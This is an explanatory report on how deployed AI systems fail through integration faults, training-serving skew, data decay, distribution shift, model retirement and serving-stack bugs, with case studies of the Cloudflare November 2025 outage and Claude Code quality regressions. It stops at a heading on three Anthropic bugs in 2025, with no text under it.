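# How deployed AI systems fail without an attacker: integration faults, decaying data, distribution shift, and the limits of monitoring and fault injection

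## What operational robustness means and why attack testing does not establish it

Operational robustness is the ability of a deployed AI system to keep working acceptably when its inputs, surroundings or components change or fail, with or without an attacker. These systems include prediction models that score loans or payments, language models that answer requests over the internet, and agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools. All of them depend on data feeds, software, computer chips and people, and a failure in any of these can make a good model give bad answers.

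Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" in a narrower sense, to mean resistance to adversarial examples. These are inputs to which someone has added a small, carefully computed change that makes a model answer wrongly. Adversarial robustness matters for security, and researchers can measure it precisely, but a model can have it and still fail in ordinary use.

### One request, from data source to action

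A bank might use a model to screen card payments. When a customer taps a card in a shop, the bank has a fraction of a second to approve or block the payment.

The shop's terminal sends the amount and the location, and the bank's files supply the customer's home address. These data can already be faulty if the address is old or the terminal sends no location. Software then turns the data into the numbers the model expects, such as the distance between the shop and the customer's home. If that software works in miles and the training software worked in kilometres, the model receives a wrong number. Engineers call such a difference training-serving skew. The model combines its inputs into a fraud score, which may also be wrong because the model learned a pattern that no longer holds or was never trained on a case like this one.

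The serving stack does the arithmetic. It consists of the routing, software, compilers and chips that turn a trained model into answers to live requests. A router can pick an outdated version of the model, and a worn chip can miscalculate. Finally, the bank's software compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. Even when the score is correct, the decision can be wrong because the threshold is wrong or because a reviewer approves everything.

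Incident records suggest that many failures arise outside the model. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the difficulty of making many computers work together. In a talk that drew on the same study, McGlohon (2021) reported that 30% of causes were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems.

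Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services show a similar spread of causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classifies severe incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 by root cause. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, incorrect use by customers for 14.1% and operators' errors for 12.7%. Attacks have no separate category, although one incident involved a malicious user who got around a limit on batch size. Each of the two studies covers a single company and counts only the incidents that someone noticed.

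### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for such chains of events long before current AI systems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error.

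In the bank's case, the old address in the customer's file is a fault that lies dormant until the customer buys something. The software then computes a distance of 1,200 kilometres when the true distance is close to zero, and this wrong value is an error. If the bank blocks the payment, the customer experiences a failure. Many errors never cause a failure. The wrong value may go unused or be overwritten, or a redundant component may compensate for it.

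The chain also repeats from one component to the next. When the address database returns an old address, the database has failed, and that address becomes an external fault for the software that calculates distances. The chain may therefore have started earlier than the bad input an investigator finds.

Avižienis and colleagues treat robustness as dependability despite external faults, and an attack as a malicious external fault. Of the 31 likely classes of fault they list, six are malicious. This count doesn't measure how often each class occurs or how much damage it does. Operational robustness is slightly broader than their term because it also covers components that fail inside the system.

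Failures differ in how easily anyone notices them. A loud failure produces a crash, a timeout or an error message. The outage at Cloudflare in November 2025, which began with an oversized input file for a bot-detection model, was mostly loud: websites across the internet showed error pages. A silent failure raises no alarm because the system returns a normal-looking answer. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* gives the example of a demand-forecasting model that keeps running while its forecasts become wildly inaccurate. (Terminology varies here. Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled failure" and keep "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.)

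In 14.5% of the severe incidents in the Microsoft data, the service returned a bad result without an error. Chen and colleagues explain that this can happen when a model fails to deploy properly and the surrounding code discards the error message, so the invalid model stays in place and serves requests. They also found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of the gap may be due to immaturity, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

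*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 people with experience of such systems to pick their five main problems with models in production. Nineteen picked silent failure, 17 picked data unlike the training data, and nine picked adversarial attacks. Still, 76.7% agreed that the software around a model should check inputs for security violations. The respondents seem to regard resistance to attack as one of several parts of robustness.

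Respondents agreed less about simpler safeguards. Only 43.3% considered input validation essential, though 70% rated it effective after seeing an example. When asked how they learn that a model has gone wrong, 19 named user feedback and 16 named monitoring tools. The researchers recruited the small sample through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and personal contacts. The counts reflect these respondents' concerns, which may differ from the problems that occur most often.

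### Wrong records, a changed world and rare cases

The survey also combined "out-of-distribution data" and "training-serving skew" into a single answer, although they are different problems that are often confused. The first usually means that the world has changed, while the second means that the training and serving software process data differently. Three other ideas are just as easy to confuse.

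Data quality decay is a growing gap between recorded data and the facts they describe. For example, a customer moves in March, but the bank's file still has the old address in June. The model that uses the file may be sound, and the remedy is to correct the file.

With distribution shift, the records are accurate, but the cases differ from those in the training data, or the same inputs now have different correct answers. Suppose a lockdown pushes people who have never shopped online to buy everything that way. A bank's model that learned from earlier habits flags these customers as suspicious, even though every record is correct. Since there are no records to correct, the bank needs fresh data and probably a new model.

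An edge case is an input or combination of conditions that was rare from the start. For example, a customer on honeymoon abroad might buy a used car by card. The customer's data are correct and payment patterns have not changed, but such purchases are so rare that the training data contain almost none. Last month's data contain almost none either, so routine retraining does not help.

A wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. If the bank mistakes decayed addresses for a change in customer behaviour and retrains the model on them, the new model learns that honest customers often shop 1,200 kilometres from home. Distance then becomes a weaker sign of fraud for every customer.

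### The worst case and the expected harm

Attack testers start from an input *x* and a set *D* of permitted changes. They look for the change that does the most damage:

worst-case loss = max over *d* in *D* of loss(*x* + *d*)

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For images, *D* usually contains all changes that shift each pixel by no more than a tiny amount. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand et al., 2025), for instance, allowed shifts of up to 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one step in an ordinary digital image. The attack adjusted the image 15 times, each time in the direction that increased the loss.

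Someone who runs a system needs a different quantity, the harm to expect from all the faults that occur in use:

operational risk = sum over fault types *k* of (how often *k* occurs) × (average harm when it does)

Most of the faults in this sum lie outside *D*. Some change the input far more than *D* permits, or in a different way. A faulty chip or an outdated model version changes the computation but not the input. In a concept shift, the correct answer changes while the input and the computation stay the same. A wrong threshold causes errors after the model has produced its output.

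An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose the bank's model adds the payment amount, in hundreds of dollars, to the distance from home, in hundreds of kilometres, and the bank blocks any payment with a total above 10. The testers can change each number by up to 0.5, so the total can change by at most 1. In their test set, every honest payment totals less than 9 and every fraudulent one more than 11, so no permitted change can flip a decision and the system gets a perfect score.

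Once the system is live, a thief spends $900 at a shop 800 kilometres from the cardholder's home. The total should be 17, but the terminal sends no location, the software fills in a zero, and the payment goes through with a total of 9. The zero changes the distance value by 8, sixteen times the change the testers allowed. The customer with the old address then spends $200 near their current home, and the bank blocks this honest payment because the total comes to 14. Later, an operator loads an old configuration file with a threshold of 2. A $200 purchase 100 kilometres from home totals 3, so the bank blocks that too, although nothing altered the input.

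| Fault | Payments affected, per million | Average harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing location read as zero | 2,000 | $4.50 | $9,000 |
| Out-of-date home address | 5,000 | $2.00 | $10,000 |
| Old threshold loaded | 1,000 | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| Crafted change within *D* | 100 | $0 | $0 |

The average of $4.50 in the first row assumes that one in 200 of those payments is a $900 theft. Altogether, the faults cost $21,000 per million payments, or 2.1 cents per payment. The attack test was accurate but covered only the last row. The total is a simplification, because faults can coincide and do more harm together than separately. Nobody knows very well how often rare faults occur, either.

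The testers could enlarge *D* somewhat by adding missing fields and wrong units, and they would learn something useful, but they would have to think of each fault beforehand. If *D* grows without limit, every model fails, because a large enough change turns an honest payment into a fraudulent one and so changes the correct answer. The maximum also ignores frequency, so a fault that occurs once a decade counts as much as one that occurs every hour.

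Some researchers have tried to account for how often inputs occur when testing robustness. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes that testers concentrate on the inputs users are most likely to send. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimates the model's robustness in each, and weights each cell by how often users' inputs fall into it. This gives a probability of misclassification per input. The method comes much closer to measuring operational risk, but it covers only the classifier and its inputs, so it would miss the old threshold.

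### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over?

This would matter less if models that withstand artificial changes also coped better with natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do. They evaluated 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, blur or adversarial changes. Others used unmodified photographs from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

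Comparing raw accuracy would have misled them, because a model that does better on the old photographs usually does better on the new ones too. They therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − accuracy expected from the model's score on the standard test set

The expected value comes from a line fitted to ordinary models. A model on that line has no special robustness, however accurate it is.

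Among the models that were not ordinary in this sense, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation for adversarial attacks was −0.05, practically zero. Training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and its gains were small and uneven. In the best case on ImageNetV2, the drop in accuracy shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while another model trained on 300 times the usual amount of data gained nothing.

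These results cover image classifiers from 2020 and earlier, and later work has partly revised them. In their fine-tuning study, Li and colleagues followed 231 models that were first trained on general image recognition and then trained further for a particular task. On one data set, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. On a separate data set, accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture showed no such decline and closely tracked ordinary accuracy. They suggest that different mechanisms underlie the two kinds of robustness, which fits the weak correlations found in 2020.

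The older synthetic tests are now much less informative. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web training sets already contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score on those corruptions may show only that the model has seen them before. The researchers designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tried them on 58 vision models and 19 human volunteers. Many models did much worse than on the old test, but the best ones matched or beat the best humans. Newer models have clearly become better at handling strange images, but these tests don't measure whether they can handle a missing location field.

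Ordinary image edits can also cause problems. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Everyday operations such as JPEG compression or a change of brightness altered those numbers enough to make the programs that relied on them less accurate. The error passed from one component to the next, as the fault-error-failure chain would suggest.

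### What attack tests can reveal

Attack testing does expose some general weaknesses, partly because random noise cannot flip a decision if no change of the same size can. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that increasing robustness to the smallest damaging change provably increases robustness to random noise. This guarantee does not extend to natural shifts in general, because the distances attackers use do not match the ways real images vary.

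Experiments support this as well. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compares 6,466 network designs and reports that those with higher accuracy under attack also tended to do better under every tested corruption except altered contrast. Taori and colleagues found exceptions to their main result. Adversarially trained models were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames for their level of accuracy, though on average they still got fewer of the difficult frames right than their ordinary counterparts. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one such model did better than its level of accuracy would predict and also better than its ordinary counterpart.

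Adversarial training sometimes helps with natural shifts, but it can also hurt. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied training data that contain a misleading shortcut. For example, if water birds nearly always appear in front of water in a set of photographs, a model can learn the background instead of the bird. Both their mathematical analysis and their experiments on artificial data showed that when the shortcut was strong and easier to learn than the real signal, adversarial changes to the training data made the classifier rely on the shortcut even more. When the shortcut was moderate, or the real signal was easy enough to learn, one common type of adversarial change had the opposite effect. A developer seldom knows beforehand which of these situations applies, and cannot find out from an attack test on the same photographs,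 because that requires pictures of water birds on land.

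## Mismatches between a model and the software around it

An integration failure occurs when a model does not match the software, configuration or services connected to it. A deployed model gets its inputs from one program and its settings from a file, and another program may format its answers. An attack test takes the model out of these surroundings and changes only its input.

Every such connection depends on assumptions, which may concern format (country codes come in capital letters), size (the list has at most 200 entries), units (distances are in kilometres), timing (the count includes everything up to this second) or version (this vocabulary file belongs to these weights). Programmers write some of them down, or add a check that rejects bad values. Many others stay unwritten because they have always held. In the bank example, every shop terminal had sent a location until then, but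 nobody had decided that they always would.

Integration failures are hard to prevent by care alone. A change that breaks an unwritten assumption can be correct in itself, and the team that makes it may not know that anyone relied on the old behaviour.

### Training-serving skew

The mix-up of miles and kilometres in the bank example is a case of training-serving skew, a kind of mismatch specific to machine learning. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, uses the term more broadly, for any difference between a model's performance in training and in live use, including differences caused by changes in the data.

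Skew arises easily because of how companies organise the work. Almeida, writing for the bank Nubank, points out that training happens in an analytical environment, such as a notebook connected to a large data store, while serving happens in the production software, and that different people usually build the two. The tasks also differ, because training software can process a year of records in one batch, whereas live software must look up data for each request as it arrives. As a result, companies often write separate code for training and serving to calculate the same quantity.

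Suppose the bank adds an input to its fraud model, the number of earlier payments on the card in the past hour. For training, an engineer computes it from last year's records, which are now complete. In live use, the number comes from a counter that receives each payment five minutes late. A thief makes a payment every two minutes, starting at 14:00.

| Payment | Time | Count from complete records | Count in live use |
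|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 14:04 | 2 | 0 |
| Fifth | 14:08 | 4 | 2 |
| Seventh | 14:12 | 6 | 4 |

If the model has learned to flag a card when the count reaches four, it stops the thief at the fifth payment in a test on historical records, but at the seventh in the live system. Nothing crashes, and no range check would reject a count of two, because it is an ordinary value. Repeating the historical test will always give the good result, because the test also uses the complete records.

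Google's guide for engineers recommends a different test that would expose the problem, which is to run the same example through the training software and the live software. The results should be identical, and a discrepancy probably means an engineering error. To prevent skew, the guide recommends sharing code between the two sides and, above all, saving the inputs that the live model received and training the next model on them. When YouTube's home page team began saving these inputs, quality improved significantly and the code became simpler.

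Saved inputs would also help the bank, because the next model would train on the delayed counts and could learn that a live count of two is already suspicious. But the counts would still arrive late, and some honest customers also make two payments in quick succession, so the model would have less information than the historical test suggested. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) explains more generally that shared code and careful matching of records by time keep values consistent, but neither measures how out of date a live value is.

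For very large systems, saving everything is too expensive. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the storage behind the recommendation models of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. These models use a long history of what each user has watched and clicked. New models frequently did better in tests on stored data and then worse in live experiments. The paper names inconsistent histories as a primary cause. Network delays put actions out of order, and signals about long videos can arrive minutes or hours late, so the history in the training data differs from the one the live model used.

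Between 2023 and 2025, the histories grew from 50 actions to 100,000, too long to copy in full for every request. For each request, ByteDance now saves only the most recent part and a version number that marks which records had arrived by then, and rebuilds the rest later. The version number is needed because a record that arrives late carries an old timestamp, so rebuilding from timestamps alone would put it in the middle of the history even though the live model never had it.

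A language model's prompts can also differ between training and live use, because software assembles them from stored data. If the software reorders fields or renames a heading, the model receives text unlike what it trained on. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a language model that ranks job candidates. Its developers use one versioned configuration to build prompts from the data in both training and live use.

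### When a provider changes or retires a model

Many companies use language models run by a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Each request their software sends names the model that should answer it. The name can be a snapshot, which refers to one fixed version, or an alias, which refers to whatever version the provider currently recommends. Software that uses an alias gets a new model whenever the provider points the alias to another version, without any change to the software's own code.

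*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently stood for. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while the model behind it has gone through several versions. The company recorded at least one of these upgrades in its public changelog, but customers could not have detected it from the model's name in their program.

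A model snapshot can start giving different answers even though its name and weights stay the same, because the provider can change the system around it. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish these changes from changes to the model itself. The surrounding system includes hidden instructions, safety filters, request routing and the amount of computation the provider allows per answer. They worked from public documents and ordinary access to the services, so they measured what providers disclose, not how often providers make undisclosed changes.

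*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a hosted model like any other software component. They would keep a set of tests for their own application and adopt an update only if it passes them. This works well when the customer can choose whether to leave a snapshot. If the model changes unannounced, the customer can't test the change before it takes effect. They would have to run the tests regularly and could at best learn of the change soon afterward.

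Retirement is more abrupt, because requests to a retired model fail, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns. Customers may also reach the model through another company that sets its own schedule. The cloud host DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives customers 14 days' notice, after which every request to the model returns a "not found" error. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of that automation service that their workflows would fail unless they picked a new model. Many of these users had probably never called Anthropic's API directly.

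Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how developers respond to such notices. He collected changes to public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and matched them with retirement dates from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For models that had already been shut down, an estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown, and the median change came 39 days after it. Popular projects did not respond faster than obscure ones. Not all the late projects were broken in the meantime, though. Among the late changes that two people checked by hand, 40% repaired a live failure and 45% mentioned no breakage.

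Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, 13% of the changes were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, most of which had about two months' notice. But moving off the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, not just replacing a model name, which may have encouraged developers to plan. One OpenAI preview model had 183 days' notice, and 97% of its changes were still late.

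Most of these failures are easy to notice because the provider returns an error, but the surrounding software can hide it. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that the coders examined, the program had caught the error and replaced it with harmless-looking output, such as an apology, an empty result or a demonstration mode. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to every picture.

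Replacing the name does not always restore the service. Some newer models reject settings that the old ones accepted, such as the old name for the limit on answer length. A replacement that runs may still answer differently. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the patches added a line of testing, so most developers seem to have swapped the model without measuring how the answers changed. Kim's sample contains only public projects whose developers eventually made the change, so it leaves out abandoned projects. Companies with paying customers may also react faster than the developers in the sample.

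### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to give every request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or a program probably sent it. Customers can block requests that look automated. On the day of the outage, Cloudflare published a postmortem describing the incident, its causes and the repairs (Cloudflare, 2025).

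The bot model took its list of inputs, called features, from a file. A database query rebuilt this file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines at once so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database to control access more precisely. Until then, an account that requested a list of a table's columns received only those in the main database. After the change, it also received the columns in a second database, which holds the underlying data. The query that generated the feature file selected columns by table name without specifying a database, so it now returned many columns twice.

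The bad file then reached the proxy, the program through which customers' traffic passes. To save time, the proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, and for this reason its programmers had set a limit of 200. The model used about 60, so the limit must have looked generous. The new file exceeded it. (Twice 60 is only 120, but Cloudflare writes that the rows "more than" doubled and gives no exact count.)

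Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of the proxy to a newer one, so both versions received the file. In the newer version, the limit check produced an error that the surrounding code did not handle, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but wrongly gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

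The same fault caused a loud failure in one program and a silent failure in the other because they handled an unusable file differently. Zero is a valid score, so a customer's blocking rule could not distinguish requests the model had never scored from requests that looked like bots. The same problem arose when the bank's software replaced a missing location with a distance of zero.

The error pages did far more immediate damage than the wrongful blocking, but an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors appeared in customers' traffic at 11:28. If every customer had still been on the older proxy, it would not have produced a wave of error pages, and the first sign of the problem would probably have been complaints from people whom websites had wrongly blocked.

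Finding the cause took much longer than noticing the failure. The new permissions had reached only part of the database cluster, so each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on where the query ran. The network recovered, failed and recovered again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence. The engineers had recently dealt with several very large attacks and suspected another.

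At 13:05 they switched two internal services to the older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage even though that version was also affected. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped its distribution at 14:24 and had an earlier file in place worldwide by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. According to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco, the outage also disrupted X, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a fault in one model's input file made other companies' models unreachable.

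In a May 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare traced this outage and another in December 2025 to programmers' habit of writing code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. If the proxy now receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, it lets traffic through without a score. Most configuration changes now also reach the network gradually. These measures would have contained the November outage. But keeping the last good file helps only when the new one is visibly broken. A file with duplicate rows but fewer than 200 features would have stayed within the limit, so another check would have had to catch it.

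### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had become less intelligent. Claude Code consists of a Claude model and a harness, the software that builds the model's prompt, keeps its history and runs its tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate causes, all changes to the harness or its settings, which together produced a confusing mix of symptoms. Customers who sent requests directly to the same models were unaffected, so a test of the models alone would have found nothing wrong.

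The trouble began on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which determines how long Claude models reason before they answer, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users could change the setting back, and Anthropic redesigned the screen several times to make this more obvious, but most users kept the default. On 7 April the company reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

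In the meantime, Anthropic had introduced a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the session history, so that at each step the model has a record of why it took the earlier ones. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper, and clears it after a period of inactivity. If a user returned after more than an hour, the whole history had to be processed again. Anthropic's engineers decided to shorten the history at that point by deleting the old reasoning once.

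The version Anthropic released on 26 March kept deleting earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, so each new request included only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Without a record of its reasons, users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the constantly changing history no longer matched the cache. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

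Six days later the company released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write long responses. To shorten them, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on 20 April.

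Each change got through for a different reason. Tests had detected the cost of the lower effort setting, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The prompt line passed because the evaluations did not cover the kind of work it harmed. (A drop of 3% is also hard to tell from chance without a large sample.)

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and typical tests don't include a wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Once they began looking, they needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

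The bug arose from how the harness, Anthropic's programming interface and the model's reasoning feature interacted, so a code reviewer who saw only one of them was unlikely to notice it. Anthropic later gave its automated review tool the faulty change again, along with all the relevant code. The tool found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not when it ran on Opus 4.6.

Internal use didn't reveal the problem, partly because many employees ran a different version from the one customers had. Google warns its engineers of a related problem, under the heading "You are not a typical end user", which is that people who build a product are too close to it to judge it as others would. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt.

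The causes were harder to separate because the first two changes overlapped in time, the third began days after the second ended, and each affected a different group of users. Together, the reports looked like a general decline, which at first resembled the normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside analysis by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 session files that the harness had already been keeping, with nearly 235,000 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to change code without reading it first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but her analysis is consistent with the causes Anthropic found.

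### How often mismatches cause incidents

Two studies of incidents at Microsoft give a better indication of how common such failures are than two well-documented cases can. Infrastructure was the most common cause of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified. Configuration, the category closest to integration failure, caused 24.5%. Some of the code bugs also belong with integration failures. Software that failed to check the data a model needed caused 6.7% of all the incidents, and faults that spanned several components caused 6.3%. If all of these are counted, which is generous, mismatches caused about 38% of the severe incidents.

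The same study shows that these services were harder to monitor and repair than Microsoft's others. Besides missing the 38.3% of incidents that people had to report, the monitors raised more false alarms: 11.0% of their alarms were false, against 3.8% for other services. The monitors were thus less complete and less accurate at the same time, and making them more sensitive would have improved the first at the expense of the second. Repairs took an average of 1.12 time units, compared with 0.65. (Microsoft does not disclose how long a unit is.)

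Engineers often restored the service without correcting the underlying fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed any code. In 15.2% of cases engineers rolled back to an earlier version of the software or its configuration, and 19.7% of the incidents ended by themselves. A rollback is quick, but a working earlier version must still be available, so it can't help a customer whose provider has retired the old model.

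Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language, vision and speech models. They attributed about 60% to the inference engine, the program that loads a model and computes its answers. Infrastructure accounted for about 20%, model configuration for 16% and operations for 4%. About four in five of the model configuration incidents were format mismatches caused by missing or wrong headers, the short labels that accompany a request and specify how to handle it.

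Monitors detected 115 of the 156 incidents, or about 74%, before any customer reported them. In 48% of the cases engineers only watched until the problem passed, while 28% required an urgent change to code or configuration. The slowest quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to resolve in April and more than about 49 hours in May.

The studies counted different things, so they do not show that engine problems have replaced infrastructure problems or that detection has improved.

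| | Chen and colleagues | Ranganathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Many generative AI services, nearly half of them unfinished | One platform for running models |
| Incidents behind the detection figures | Hundreds of thousands, of all severities | 156, all severe |
| Incidents behind the causes | A severe subset of undisclosed size | The same 156 |
| Timeouts and slow answers | A symptom | A cause, under "inference engine" |
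| Wrong deployment settings | Mostly "configuration" | "Infrastructure" |
| Incidents with several causes | The most prominent one counts | The one that the summary mentions earliest counts |

How the studies classify slow answers matters most. Chen and colleagues recorded degraded performance as the symptom in 49.8% of severe incidents and then looked for its cause. Ranganathan and colleagues put timeouts, exhausted memory and sudden delays in the inference engine category, where they make up about three quarters of incidents. If they had traced the causes one step further, some of those incidents might have counted as infrastructure or configuration.

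The detection figures also cover different kinds of failure. All 156 incidents in the later study are listed under an error code, a number that a server returns when it cannot answer properly, so each failure was at least partly visible. Chen and colleagues also counted silent failures, which they note users often had to report. The 74% detection rate for visible failures is therefore very weak evidence of how often silent ones are detected.

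Companies that run a model on their own machines face more mismatches, because they have to assemble the software themselves. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) examined 705 failures that users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, open-weight models that anyone can download, had reported on GitHub by April 2025. About 45% of the failures came from the environment (the machines and supporting software), about 25% from users' own settings or mistakes, and 14% from bugs in the models' code and the software that accompanies it.

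Of the failures, 61.1% were crashes and 33.9% were wrong or unusable output. The most common fault was an incompatibility between components, for instance between a model and a particular version of a software library. Of the 229 failures it caused, 149 were crashes, but in 67 the model kept running and gave bad output. As with Cloudflare's two proxies, which reacted differently to one file, the same broad class of fault led to both outcomes, depending on which component received the mismatched part.

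Faults in the handling of text were silent much more often. Of 51 such failures, 41 led to wrong output and 10 to a crash. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces before the model receives it, and special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the tokenizer or the markers differ from those used in training, the model receives a distorted conversation, which is a form of training-serving skew. In one case, an updated tokenizer no longer worked properly with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and the output was malformed.

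These proportions probably understate silent failures, because a user whose program crashes has an error message to post, while one who gets slightly worse answers may blame the model or notice nothing. The search terms also favoured visible failures, since they included "error", "crash" and "fail", although "incorrect" and "unexpected" were on the list too. Of the 705 reports, 449 concerned Qwen. Many reports came from people who were still trying to get a model to run, so the study is much more informative about what goes wrong when people put these systems together than about what goes wrong after months of steady use.

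## Wrong computation in the serving stack: routing, compilers and faulty chips

A trained model is a large collection of fixed numbers, called weights. If a router, compiler or chip in the serving stack changes the arithmetic done with these weights, the answers can get worse even though the model, prompt and harness are unchanged.

### Token sampling and number precision

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them. Because even absurd tokens have some small probability, the software discards the unlikely ones before the draw. In a common method called top-p sampling, it keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total a threshold such as 0.99. A setting called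 temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

Suppose a model has written "Water boils at 100 degrees" and gives "Celsius" a probability of 90%, "centigrade" 6%, "at" 3.5% and all other tokens 0.5% combined. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps only the first three tokens. If a bug then removes "Celsius", the model continues with "centigrade" about 63% of the time and with "at" about 37%. Either can make a sensible sentence, so a reader would not notice the bug. In a computer program, where often only one token is correct, the same bug could break the code.

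The scores are only approximate, because computers store them in a limited number of bits. The usual 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which gives the number's scale as a power of two, and 23 for the fraction, which places the number between that power and the next. A 16-bit format called bf16 keeps the sign and all eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits. It covers almost the same range in half the memory, but with much larger gaps between neighbouring numbers.

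Between 8 and 16, bf16 values are 0.0625 apart. Token scores of 10.01 and 10.02 differ in the 32-bit format, but both round to 10.0 in bf16. This rounding does little harm by itself, since the two tokens were almost equally likely. It can cause errors when two parts of a program use different precision. In a simplified example, one part finds the highest score in 32 bits, 10.02, and another keeps every token whose score is at least that high, but reads the scores in bf16. Both scores are then 10.0, which is below 10.02, so the second part drops the best token.

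### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

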